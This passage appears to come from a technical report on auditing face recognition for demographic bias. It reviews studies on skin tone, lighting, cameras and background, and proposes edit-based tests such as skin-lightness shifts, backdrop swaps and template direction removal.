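Most face research has used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Type I always burns and never tans, and type VI never burns. The Monk scale, which Google introduced, has ten shades and no medical meaning. Software can also calculate the individual typology angle (ITA) from the average colour of the skin pixels:

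$$\mathrm{ITA}=\frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)$$

Here *L*\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and *b*\* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). A higher ITA means lighter skin. A cheek with an *L*\* of 70 and a *b*\* of 15 has an ITA of 53°, and a cheek with the same *b*\* but an *L*\* of 40 has an ITA of −34°. But if dim light lowers the first cheek's *L*\* to 55, its ITA falls to 18°, although the person's skin hasn't changed.

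In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021) reduced this problem by using the grey backdrop of the MORPH mugshots, which should look the same in every picture. Their software multiplies all the red values in a photograph by 119/*R*, where *R* is the average red value of the backdrop, and does the same for green and blue. They also had three people give Fitzpatrick ratings to 982 of the photographs, and all three agreed on only 36%. Showing the raters reference faces did not make them more consistent, and correcting the colours helped only slightly.

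Most image collections have no grey backdrop. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, tested an ITA method on 7,299 pictures with varied lighting, about three-quarters of them generated by AI. The method chose the correct category out of six 25% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Lu also had annotators label the pictures with the Monk scale and an older scale of 36 shades, but they reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the pictures.

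*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared photographs with readings from a colormeter, a device that lights a small patch of skin and measures its colour. The readings came from 345 people, 181 Black and 164 White, at a laboratory that tests equipment for the US Department of Homeland Security. The photographs came from different cameras over several years, under the same office lighting. The lightness of one person's face typically varied by 38 or 39 units between pictures, three times the average difference between the Black and White groups. The correlation between photograph and colormeter was 0.45, but it rose to 0.92 for photographs from a single camera with a correction for the grey backdrop.

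The Fitzpatrick scale predicted measured skin lightness poorly, even when people rated themselves. Their ratings accounted for 48% of the variation in lightness, while whether they were Black or White accounted for 72%.

These errors can lead an auditor to the wrong cause. Howard and colleagues simulated similarity scores that depended on age, gender and measured lightness, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the factors for a model of the scores, and repeated this on 1,000 random samples of the people. With colormeter readings, the procedure included lightness 97% of the time and race 17% of the time. With lightness estimated from the mixed photographs, it included lightness only 29% of the time and race almost always, because race predicted a person's real skin tone better than the noisy estimate did. A study that finds an effect of race but none of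 skin tone is therefore weak evidence that skin tone has no effect if the researchers measured tone from ordinary photographs.

### A lightness edit, step by step

A controlled edit avoids much of this difficulty, because it measures the effect of a known change and doesn't need the person's true skin tone. It could go as follows:

1. Choose genuine and impostor pairs of real photographs from each group, including many that score near the operator's threshold, and align them as the deployed system would.
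2. Use segmentation software to label the skin. Leave out the eyes, eyebrows and lips, include any visible ears and neck, and soften the edge of the region so that the edit doesn't draw an outline around the face.
3. Shift the *L*\* of the skin by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 and +15, and check that few pixels reach pure black or white. The shift of zero shows whether the editing software itself changes the score.
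4. Compute the score with one photograph edited, and again with both edited by the same amount.
5. Apply the same shift to a similar number of pixels outside the skin, as a placebo, and compare the two changes in score.
6. Count how many pairs cross the threshold in each direction.

Editing one photograph in a pair tests something different from editing both. If darkening one photograph lowers the score, the matcher may be using skin tone to tell people apart, or it may just be sensitive to lighting. That alone would not put darker-skinned people at a disadvantage. If skin tone explains why a group has more false matches, impostor scores should rise when both faces are darkened.

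Suppose the auditor takes the photographs of Ana and Bea that wrongly matched at 0.43 and lightens the skin in both by 10 units, and the score falls by 0.05 to 0.38, below the threshold of 0.40. As a placebo, the auditor instead lightens the same amount of hair and backdrop, and the score falls by only 0.01, to 0.42. Most of the effect is therefore specific to the skin. If the placebo had also lowered the score to 0.38, the drop might just be a result of altering the pictures.

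A constant shift isn't quite what a camera would record from darker skin. For all but very dark colours, *L*\* + 16 is proportional to the cube root of the light reflected. Skin that reflects a fraction *r* as much light would therefore have a lightness of

$$L^*_{\text{new}}=r^{1/3}\,(L^*+16)-16$$

If *r* is one half, a cheek at 70 falls to 52 and a shadow beside it falls from 50 to 36. The contrast between them shrinks from 20 units to 16, whereas a constant shift would keep it at 20. Both versions are worth running, since the shift isolates average lightness and the scaling is closer to a real difference in skin, except in shiny highlights.

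Asking an AI image editor to darken the skin would be simpler, but the editor may change much more than skin tone. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that face similarity scores fell with every successive edit. The largest drop came at the first edit, when a generated picture replaced the real photograph. Editors also tend to lighten skin, which would bias a test of skin tone. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) found lighter skin in 62 to 71% of edited portraits, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, compared with 44% for White people.

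### Edit tests on other software

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, edited skin lightness to find out why an IBM gender classifier did worst on darker-skinned women. They did not test face recognition. In photographs of members of parliament, the classifier correctly identified the gender of 82.5% of darker-skinned women and 98.5% of lighter-skinned women. The researchers changed only the skin's brightness, either by adding a constant or by matching its distribution of brightness to another person's. The second method looked more realistic.

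The score runs from 0 for female to 1 for male. Lightening the skin in images of the 212 darker-skinned women changed it by 0.1 or less in 87% of cases with the constant shift and 77% with the realistic one. Darkening the skin in images of the 296 lighter-skinned women caused no new errors with the constant shift and two with the realistic one. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

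That seems right for the constant shift but slightly too strong for the realistic one. The realistic shift lowered the average score by 0.003 to 0.071 (95% interval), and the classifier correctly classified nine darker-skinned women only after it. The classifier originally made 33 errors on these women, so nine corrections would be about a quarter of them. The net reduction would be smaller if lightening also caused new errors, so most of the gap must have another cause.

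The choice of test images can make an audit misleading. In August 2026, Xu's *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* tested four programs that score how attractive or well made an image is. Developers use these programs, which do not recognise faces, to filter training data for image generators. Xu lightened and darkened skin by up to 15 *L*\* units in 54 AI-generated images and 210 real photographs. On the generated faces, scores from one program, LAION-Aesthetics, appeared to favour darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211 between lightening and darkening. On real photographs, the asymmetry was much smaller and in the opposite direction, at +0.032. Xu attributes most of the first result to how the generator renders different skin tones.

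On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics generally scored the unedited picture highest and gave lower scores when skin tone was shifted in either direction. The same shift outside the skin lowered the score 0.81 times as much (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19), so the two effects could easily be equal. Without this placebo, an auditor might have reported sensitivity to skin tone when LAION-Aesthetics was mainly sensitive to editing. A face matcher could behave differently, but the same two precautions apply.

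### Skin tone, brightness and false matches

In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020), Krishnapriya and others tested whether darker skin is more common among the pairs most likely to cause false matches. They used only African-American men from MORPH, so differences between racial groups in face shape or hairstyle could not affect the result. They compared impostor pairs that scored just above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the range of impostor scores. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph from I to VI.

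The two sets of ratings were nearly the same for both matchers, ArcFace and an older one. Type V was the most common in each set, followed by IV, VI and III. Repeating the test with colour correction, six raters and automatic ITA measurements gave much the same result.

The samples were large enough to reveal a strong effect. Krishnapriya and colleagues report sampling 500 pairs from each region. Suppose 20% of the photographs in the middle region were type VI, and that such photographs were twice as likely as others to appear in a high-scoring pair. Type VI would then make up 0.4/1.2, or 33%, of the high-scoring photographs, and sampling error on about a thousand photographs is only one or two percentage points. Inconsistent ratings would blur the difference but probably not hide it. A small effect could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also can't rule out a difference between very light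 skin and the rest, because almost none of the men were type I or II.

The experiment found that pairs with the same skin tone were more common among the high scores. This would happen if the matcher used skin tone as one cue to identity, or used something that varies with it, such as lighting. In either case, two men with the same skin tone would tend to score higher, whether their skin is dark or light.

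Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, found a similar pattern for face brightness, which depends on both skin and lighting. They measured brightness as the average grey level, from 0 to 255, of the skin above the bottom of the nose, excluding the nose, eyes and eyebrows. Average brightness in MORPH was 139 for African-American men, 144 for African-American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. The table gives false matches per 10,000 impostor pairs, at a threshold that gives 1 for Caucasian men. "Middle" means the middle 70% of all photographs by brightness, "very dark" and "very bright" mean the extreme 5% at each end, and the last column pairs a fairly dark photograph with a fairly bright one. A dash marks combinations with fewer than a million pairs.

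| Group | Matcher | Both middle | Both very dark | Both very bright | One dark, one bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American women | ArcFace | 32.7 | 51.9 | – | 13.6 |
| African-American men | ArcFace | 3.7 | 4.6 | – | 1.7 |
| Caucasian women | ArcFace | 3.6 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Caucasian men | ArcFace | 1.0 | – | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| African-American women | Commercial | 2.6 | 2.9 | – | 1.3 |
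| African-American men | Commercial | 0.3 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 |
| Caucasian women | Commercial | 5.3 | – | 9.2 | – |
| Caucasian men | Commercial | 1.0 | – | 1.7 | 0.2 |

False matches are more common when both faces are very dark or both are very bright, and less common when the two differ in brightness. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher rates to lost detail, because brightness varies less across a badly exposed face. On average, a pixel differed from its face's mean brightness by about 35 grey levels in photographs of medium brightness, but by about 24 in the darkest ones.

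But brightness does not explain the racial gap. Among pairs in the middle brightness range, ArcFace falsely matched African-American women nine times as often as Caucasian women. Averaged across the listed brightness combinations, weighted by number of pairs, the false match rate for African-American women is 32.7 per 10,000, the same as in the middle range alone. Very dark pairs are too rare to raise the overall rate much, and pairs of unequal brightness offset their effect.

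The middle range is wide, so African-American faces within it are probably still darker on average than Caucasian ones. Wu and colleagues also tested narrower bands, but for these they report only *d*′, which here measures the distance between genuine and impostor scores. When both photographs were between 160 and 200, *d*′ was 10.0 for African-American men and 9.2 for Caucasian men, so the scores were better separated for African-American men. For women, *d*′ was 8.4 for African-Americans and 8.6 for Caucasians.

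On the same photographs, the commercial matcher falsely matched African-American women half as often as Caucasian women in the middle range, and African-American men about a third as often as Caucasian men. Because the direction of the gap depends on the matcher, a property of the photographs, such as skin tone, lighting or face shape, can't explain it alone. Wu and colleagues don't know what photographs the vendor trained on. If they included MORPH, which has more African-American than Caucasian people, the low rates might not carry over to other collections.

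### Cameras and missed matches

Skin tone has a clearer connection with false non-matches, and the camera seems to be largely responsible. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) analysed 11 commercial systems at a test event run by the Department of Homeland Security. They used controlled photographs with a grey backdrop to estimate how much light each person's skin reflected. Measurements from this kind of photograph later agreed well with those from the colormeter. According to Sirotin, a co-author, similarity scores for pairs of images of the same person rose with the lightness of the face, and lightness predicted these scores better than race did.

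The size of the effect varied by camera system, although all 11 systems used the same matcher. If the matcher simply handled dark skin badly, the effect should have been similar for every camera that recorded dark skin well. NIST's explanation, that some cameras underexpose dark skin, fits these results better. In later slides, Sirotin (2022) reports that commercial systems do not reproduce skin tone reliably.

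Overexposed light skin can cause the same trouble. In MORPH, two photographs of the same woman get lower similarity scores on average for Caucasian women than for African-American women. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, matched pairs of photographs from the two groups by how much face brightness differed within each pair. The gap in scores, measured by *d*′, shrank by 24% in the 10,000 pairs from each group with the smallest brightness differences, and by 47% in the 1,000 with the smallest. Average scores rose in both groups, but more for Caucasian women. Photographs with nearly equal brightness may also have been taken on the same day, though, so part of the improvement could reflect less ageing or fewer changes of hairstyle.

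A system can also fail before matching, when it doesn't get a usable picture of a person. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two kiosks intended for travel checks on 624 volunteers and measured the volunteers' skin tone with a colormeter. One kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people, and the other failed with 44. The kiosk with 44 failures used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library.

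The researchers then ran three detectors on the pictures from the better kiosk. Using a statistical model that held glasses and head coverings constant, they estimated that the old OpenCV detector missed 0.3% of people with the lightest skin and 24% of those with the darkest. The 24% estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, but the trend is clear. A newer neural network found every face in the same pictures. Even the old detector missed only 0.3% overall on carefully posed photographs against a grey backdrop.

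This is good evidence of reliance on skin lightness, because the people and pictures stayed the same while the detector changed, and the model selected measured lightness over race. But the fault is in detection. An attribution map of the matcher could not reveal it, because the matcher receives no crop when the detector finds no face. An outcome audit that starts from ready-made crops would also miss it.

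### Experiments with generated faces

Generated faces let researchers vary one property of a picture while holding others nearly constant. Two studies from 2025 used them to examine racial gaps, but neither varied skin tone on its own.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated about 44,000 usable faces and changed their brightness, contrast, blur, pose and resolution. They used ArcFace to search for the altered faces in databases of 167 originals. False positives were most common near the original quality and became rarer as the pictures got worse, while misses increased. Black women generally had the most false positives, and Black and Asian women the most misses.

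The false positives are hard to attribute to the matcher because they depend on how different the generated people are from one another. Only about 5% of the usable faces were Black, and if the generator learned less variety for Black women, any matcher would confuse their faces more easily. The brightness edit also affects groups unequally. It adds up to 100 grey levels to every pixel and caps the result at 255. At the full 100, a cheek at 190 turns pure white and loses its detail, while one at 130 becomes 230 and keeps it.

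For *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) generated ten pictures of each of 1,000 synthetic people, 200 in each of five ethnic groups, and varied lighting, pose and expression separately. They attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. These shares add up to 100% because the model includes no other factors, so face shape, skin tone or training data could cause most of the gap without changing them. The shares also have no error bars. The paper gives ArcFace's largest gap between groups as 6.3 percentage points, but the rates it lists range from 93.8% to 98.2%, a gap of only 4.4 points. The 42% is therefore weak evidence that lighting drives racial gaps, although lighting probably plays some role, given the cameras in the government tests.

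### Skin tone, lighting, face shape or training

Skin tone and lighting together affect false non-matches, and better photographs could reduce them. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy was highest at brightness levels of roughly 160 to 205, a range that included about 60% of the Caucasian photographs in MORPH but only about a quarter of the African-American ones. They suggest adjusting the light for each person.

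Lighting explains much less of the racial gap in false matches, and the direct evidence against darker skin as a cause is moderately strong. It is also not obvious how using skin tone as a cue to identity would produce the gap. In MORPH, facial brightness varied more among African Americans (standard deviation about 33) than among Caucasians (about 25), so a matcher that used brightness should, if anything, distinguish African Americans more easily.

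Face shape remains a possible explanation, but it is largely untested. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* balanced facial measurements only when comparing women with men, not when comparing racial groups. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) studied five commercial matchers for a related effect they call "broad homogeneity", in which a matcher gives higher scores to pairs of different people who share a gender or race. The facial features that cause this effect, and the groups for which it is strongest, could well depend on what the matcher learned in training.

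Training data is the best-supported explanation for the gap. Huber and colleagues found that leaving African faces out of training nearly tripled the errors on them, and some Chinese algorithms in NIST's tests had few false matches on East Asian faces. The commercial matcher's reversed gap also fits, although the matcher's training data is unknown. But Huber and colleagues also found that training on equal numbers of photographs from each group did not remove the gap, so the balance of the training set can't fully explain it.

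None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to edit skin lightness alone and measure a face matcher's scores. The MORPH photographs would suit this test. African-American women's faces would need to be lightened by roughly 18 units of *L*\* to match the average brightness of Caucasian women's faces. If skin tone caused the ninefold gap in ArcFace's false matches, lightening both photographs in each pair by that amount should lower the rate from about 33 per 10,000 towards 4. If the rate stayed near 33, skin lightness could explain little of the gap for that matcher.

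## Testing the background

Background is easier to test than skin tone, because an auditor can replace the background of a photograph without changing the person. Researchers have come close to running this test on face matchers, but the cleanest published version probably used photographs with very little background to remove. Most other experiments compare the face with everything around it, so they can't separate the effect of the background from that of hair, ears, neck and clothes.

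### When background can matter

The backdrop can affect a score only if some of it is in the crop, so loose crops are riskier than tight ones. The network must also have learned to respond to it. If many of an actress's training photographs come from one film premiere, the network can reduce its training errors by recognising the premiere's backdrop.

The effect of the backdrop also depends on the database. Suppose one police station photographs everyone against a blue wall while the others use grey. A matcher that responds to backdrops would give higher scores to pairs of people photographed at that station, and so would falsely match them more often. If every station used the same grey wall, the backdrop couldn't help to tell people apart.

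*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022), prepared for Germany's cybersecurity agency, concludes that background has no significant influence on recognition because current matchers take closely cropped faces. It infers this from how matchers work rather than from an experiment. It also dismisses an older worry that lines and curves behind a person might confuse the face detector, since detectors have improved and software can choose the largest face it finds. But second faces in the background caused some of the errors in the British police test.

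### How much the surroundings reveal

In *DeepFake Detection Based on Discrepancies Between Faces and their Context*, Nirkin, Wolf and colleagues (2020) wanted to detect face swaps by checking whether a face and its surroundings belong to the same person. They trained three networks of the same design to identify 8,631 people. On photographs held back from training, the network that received only the face was right 95.1% of the time, the one that received only the surroundings 87.1%, and the one that received both 97.0%.

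The surroundings included hair, ears and neck, so the 87.1% is at best a rough upper limit on what the backdrop alone could reveal. The researchers also enlarged the detector's box by 20% to include more of the surroundings. A network that never receives a face has to use whatever else is in the image, so its success doesn't show that an ordinary matcher would rely on the surroundings too. The network that received both the face and its surroundings had an error rate of 3.0%, compared with 4.9% for the face alone. The surroundings therefore seem to add some information even when the face is visible, though hair could account for all of it.

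*On Face Segmentation, Face Swapping, and Face Perception* (2017) describes a test of an existing matcher, which is closer to an audit. The researchers swapped faces between photographs of different people in the LFW collection, then had the matcher compare each swapped photograph with an unaltered one. The matcher was right for 98.1% of the original pairs. When they moved a person's face into a stranger's photograph, it was still right for 86 to 92% of pairs, depending on the swapping method. When they kept the person's photograph but replaced the face with a stranger's, it was right for 65 to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

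The matcher evidently used something outside the swapped area, but a stranger's photograph differs in hair, head shape and skin tone as well as backdrop, and the software blends that skin tone into the face. Swapping faces between two photographs of the same person lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. That swap usually changes the backdrop too but leaves hair and head shape roughly the same, so the backdrop probably explains little of the larger losses.

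A shared setting can help identify people in photo albums. Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2017), in *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections*, trained networks on different regions of album photographs. Choosing among 366 people, the networks were correct 83.9% of the time with a crop of the whole head and 74.5% with a crop of the face. The gap of nearly ten points reflects both hair and background. With the whole scene, including the person, they were correct 27.1% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

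Many of these photographs were taken moments apart. When the researchers separated each person's photographs by day or by a visible change in appearance, accuracy for the head crop fell to 40.7%. A specialised face recogniser's accuracy fell much less, from 68.5% to 60.5%. It started lower than the head crop partly because it can't handle people facing away from the camera. The new split changed hairstyles, make-up and clothing as well as settings, so the fall can't be attributed to background alone. Still, it gives an auditor good reason to choose genuine pairs from different days, because a system could match pairs from a single session by their background and appear accurate.

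### Removing the background

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* comes closest to a direct test. It replaced the background of aligned 112-pixel crops with a flat area, using two programs to separate the person from the background. The table gives the equal error rate of four matchers.

| Crop | ArcFace | LVFace-L | TopoFR-R100 | EdgeFace-XS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04% | 0.25% | 0.04% | 0.39% |
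| Background removed with BiRefNet | 0.05% | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.34% |
| Background removed with MediaPipe | 0.63% | 0.82% | 0.65% | 0.91% |

Removing the background with BiRefNet made almost no difference, but removing it with MediaPipe raised ArcFace's error rate about sixteenfold. Both programs were supposed to remove the same thing, so most of the extra errors must come from how MediaPipe separated the person from the background. An auditor who had used only MediaPipe could easily have reported that all four matchers rely on the background.

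Average scores would not have revealed the problem. The similarity between a crop and its edited copy averaged 0.969 with BiRefNet and 0.960 with MediaPipe. A few badly cut crops could raise the error rate a lot while hardly changing the average, so an auditor should check by eye the masks of the pairs whose scores changed most.

The BiRefNet result is only partly reassuring, because the photographs probably came from Color FERET, a studio collection with nearly uniform backdrops. On the benchmark's other collection, which has everyday photographs, ArcFace's error rate was 0.21% before any editing, far above the 0.04% in the table. The only results for everyday photographs after background removal use MediaPipe and images compressed to about a kilobyte. With WebP, removing the background raised ArcFace's error rate from 0.42% to 0.99% and EdgeFace-XS's from 2.07% to 2.58%, though poor masks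 could explain both increases.

Tighter crops also remove background, but they are a poor substitute for editing it. In the same benchmark, the standard crop places the eyes 31% of the crop's width apart. Enlarging the face until the eyes were 52% apart raised ArcFace's error rate from 0.04% to 5.60%. That crop also cuts off the hairline and jaw, and it makes the face larger than the matcher was designed for.

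*The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017) avoids the second problem by training networks on each kind of crop and testing them on the same kind. Tight crops worked best with one training collection, and loose crops were very slightly ahead with the other. If background were a strong cue, loose crops should have had a clearer advantage.

### Adding surroundings to training photographs

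Banerjee, Scheirer and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Shape & Context on the Face Recognition Performance*, changed the training photographs instead of the test photographs. They further trained one network in four separate runs, each using 111,276 real photographs and the same number of computer-rendered faces. The runs covered two rendering methods, each tried once with black surroundings and once with hair, neck, clothes and a backdrop. With both methods, the network did better on a standard test when the rendered faces had surroundings. The published results are curves, without a figure for the size of the gain.

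This doesn't show that the network used backgrounds to identify people. For one of the two methods, software generated a separate background for each picture, so the background was unlikely to be a reliable clue to identity. The network may instead have learned to ignore backgrounds, which would help on the test photographs because they all have them.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested face shape by wrapping the same facial texture around different three-dimensional heads. Matching became less accurate, especially for faces turned to the side. Accuracy fell more for Asian faces than for Caucasian faces, possibly because there were fewer Asian heads to choose from and the chosen ones were less alike.

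### Networks not built for faces

The results for face matchers don't apply to general-purpose image networks, which some companies use to find similar pictures. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tested four of these networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and found that context influenced their templates more than the face did. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) varied the crop size on LFW and found that general-purpose networks relied on context around the face, but some did noticeably worse on the full photographs. An auditor should therefore check what kind of network a product uses before assuming that the background of a photograph doesn't matter.

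Background can also be useful. Anti-spoofing software distinguishes a live person from a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021), in *Myope Models*, trained such software with and without the background. Including the background cut their best model's equal error rate from 1.26% to 0.24%, and from 23.6% to 3.9% when they tested that model on a different collection.

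Error rates alone couldn't show which parts of the background helped. Attribution maps of a few examples highlighted reflections on a screen and the pin holding up a printed photograph, neither of which anyone had labelled. For a paper mask, the maps highlighted the mask itself. Neto and colleagues did not edit out the pin to see whether the model's answer changed, so its reliance on the pin is plausible but unconfirmed.

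### The background-swap test

An auditor should edit the aligned crop, so that a new backdrop can't change where the detector places the face. The auditor can choose pairs as for the skin-lightness edit, except that the two photos in each genuine pair should come from different days. Segmentation software then separates the person, including hair, neck and clothes, from the backdrop. Given the MediaPipe results, it makes sense to run two segmentation programs and drop any crop on which they clearly disagree. *On Hallucinating Context and Background Pixels from a Face Mask* (2018) describes a way to blend in a new backdrop at several levels of detail, which avoids a hard outline around the person.

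As well as blanking the backdrops, the auditor has to test the two photographs with different backdrops. Two people in front of the same blank grey still share a backdrop, so a matcher that gives higher scores to matching backdrops may score them about the same as before. As a control, the auditor can replace the backdrop with another picture of the same wall, which involves the same cutting and blending but leaves the setting unchanged.

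In this invented example, an auditor takes 1,000 impostor pairs photographed against the same blue wall, and 60 of them score at or above the threshold of 0.40.

| Edit | Average change in score | Matches lost | Matches gained | False matches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wall, different picture (control) | −0.002 | 3 | 2 | 59 |
| Both backdrops plain grey | −0.003 | 5 | 3 | 58 |
| One backdrop replaced with a different scene | −0.030 | 41 | 1 | 20 |

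Replacing one backdrop removes 39 more false matches than the control does, about two-thirds of the original 60. Testing only by blanking would have shown almost none of this effect.

The auditor can then compare this result with the attribution maps. For a map *G*, the background's share of the credit is

$$A=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{background}}|G(x,y)|}{\sum_{(x,y)}|G(x,y)|}$$

Suppose the background fills 15% of the crop and *A* is 10%. The background gets less credit per pixel than the person, and an auditor who had only the maps would probably dismiss it. But for a pair that scores 0.42, a drop of just 0.03, or 7% of the score, is enough to reverse the decision, so the background can be involved in a large share of the errors even when it gets little of the credit.

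Conversely, if *A* were 30% but swapping backdrops changed scores no more than the control did, the map would be wrong about the background. Running the attribution tool again after the swap is another check, because a faithful similarity map should show a smaller contribution from the background once the backdrops no longer match.

George and colleagues offer a way to compare background with face. They cover equal areas of each, in both photographs, and subtract one drop in similarity from the other:

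$$\mathrm{FII}=\Delta_{\text{face}}-\Delta_{\text{background}}$$

A positive result means that covering the face matters more than covering an equal area of background. The areas must be equal because a larger patch would normally remove more information wherever it was. Another test uses face swapping to put a different person into the same scene, then checks whether the original photograph is closer to that picture or to one of the original person elsewhere. A sound face matcher should nearly always choose the original person.

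### Background and demographic gaps

There is almost no direct evidence on whether background contributes to differences in error rates between demographic groups. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated its effect. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work on the causes of such gaps and mentions hairstyle and features of face regions, but not background. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) made everything outside the head white in its generated faces. This was a sensible way to keep background from affecting the results, but it meant the study could not measure background's effect.

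Some gaps clearly have causes other than the background. The MORPH mugshots have a plain grey backdrop, so differences in background can't explain why ArcFace falsely matched African-American women nine times as often as Caucasian women.

Background could matter more when groups are photographed in different places. NIST, for example, sorted visa photographs by country of birth. If most applicants from one country were photographed against the same office wall, pairs from that country would share a backdrop more often than pairs from a country with many offices. A matcher that responded to the wall would then have a higher false match rate for the first country, which would look like a problem with its people's faces in an outcome audit. Tight crops and plain backdrops probably keep this effect small. An auditor with office records could test for it by comparing impostor pairs from the same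 office with pairs from different offices in the same country, then swapping backdrops in the first set. If the wall caused the difference, the false match rate in the first set should fall towards the rate in the second.

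## Reading named attributes from the template

Attribution maps identify places in a photograph, not attributes such as colour or style. Other tools are used to find attributes in the numbers that make up the template. If an auditor could find the part of a template that represents long hair, they could remove it and recompute the score without editing the photograph.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from templates. The tester trains it on templates of photographs with known labels, without changing the matcher. The simplest probes multiply each number in the template by a weight and add up the results. If a probe predicts the attribute better than chance on new photographs, the template encodes that attribute, though the matcher may not rely on it.

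In *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions* (2025), Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues trained probes for 47 attributes on templates from two networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. They also introduced CLIP-SMU, which compares templates with captions. To build it, they retrained the text half of CLIP, a general-purpose network that matches pictures with text, so that a caption such as "bald" lands close to the templates of bald people.

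The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for some of the attributes. The AUC is the chance that a random photograph with the attribute scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Attribute | AdaFace, probe | AdaFace, captions | SwinFace, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.77 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| White | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Female | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
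| Bald | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Blond hair | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Moustache | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Lipstick | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

SwinFace's developers trained it to recognise attributes and expressions as well as identities, so its near-perfect results are expected. Manojlovska and colleagues infer from AdaFace's lower results that its training discards much of this information, and that its templates should be fairly robust to changes in these attributes.

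The probes cannot show that, because a low AUC may only mean that the probe is poor. With the same AdaFace templates, the AUC for brown eyes was 0.64 when one classifier predicted all 47 attributes and 0.76 when each attribute had its own classifier. The captions, which also used these templates, did worse than the probes on every attribute in the table. Ozturk and colleagues found that AdaFace's accuracy did depend on whether men had beards.

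A high AUC can mislead too. Suppose the templates of long-haired people average 0.01 along some direction and everyone else's average −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each group. A probe for long hair would reach an AUC of about 0.92. But when the matcher compares two long-haired people, this direction adds only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to their score on average, which is too little to matter.

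Probes also need labels. "Black" is one of the 47 attributes, but skin tone and long hair are not. A probe for "Black" might rely mainly on face shape.

### Removing a direction

The weights of a simple probe define a concept direction, along which templates move as an attribute becomes more likely. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found directions for the eyes, nose and lower face, and for pose, lighting and expression. Once an auditor knows an attribute's direction, they can remove that attribute from the template.

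If *w* is the list of weights, the direction is *u* = *w*/‖*w*‖, which has length 1. The part of a template *x* that lies along it is (*x*·*u*)*u*, and subtracting that part gives

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose templates had only two numbers and the second encoded long hair, so that the hair direction was *u* = (0, 1). A photograph of Ana with her hair down gives (0.6, 0.8), and one of Bea, who also has long hair, gives (−0.28, 0.96). Their cosine similarity is −0.168 + 0.768 = 0.60, a false match at a threshold of 0.40. Removing the hair direction leaves (0.6, 0) and (−0.28, 0), which point in opposite directions, so the score falls to −1. A photograph of Ana with her hair tied back gives (0.96, −0.28) and scores 0.35 against her first one, below the threshold. After the removal, both of Ana's templates point the same way, so the score rises to 1.

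These changes are extreme because only one number is left, and the cosine of two single numbers can only be 1 or −1. With 512 numbers the effect is usually much smaller. For templates *a* and *b* of length 1 that lie *p* = *a*·*u* and *q* = *b*·*u* along the direction, the score *s* becomes

$$s'=\frac{s-pq}{\sqrt{(1-p^2)(1-q^2)}}$$

If Ana and Bea score 0.43, with *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.4, the direction contributes 0.12 of the score. Removing it lowers the score to 0.31/0.874 = 0.35, so the system no longer falsely matches them.

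This calculation uses the matcher's own comparison rule, so a change in the score proves that the score depended on that direction. But the direction may represent differences in face shape between women and men as well as long hair. To check, the auditor could train the probe on women alone, then edit the hair in some photographs and see whether their templates move along the direction.

An unchanged score isn't conclusive either, since the template may encode hair in several directions. The auditor should train a new probe on the altered templates and, if it still works, remove its direction as well. Each removal also removes other information, so the test needs a control. A direction for an unrelated attribute, along which the templates have equally large components, would be a fairer control than a random direction. A 512-number template typically has a component of only about 1/√512,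 or 0.044, along a random direction, and removing it would change the score by only about 0.002.

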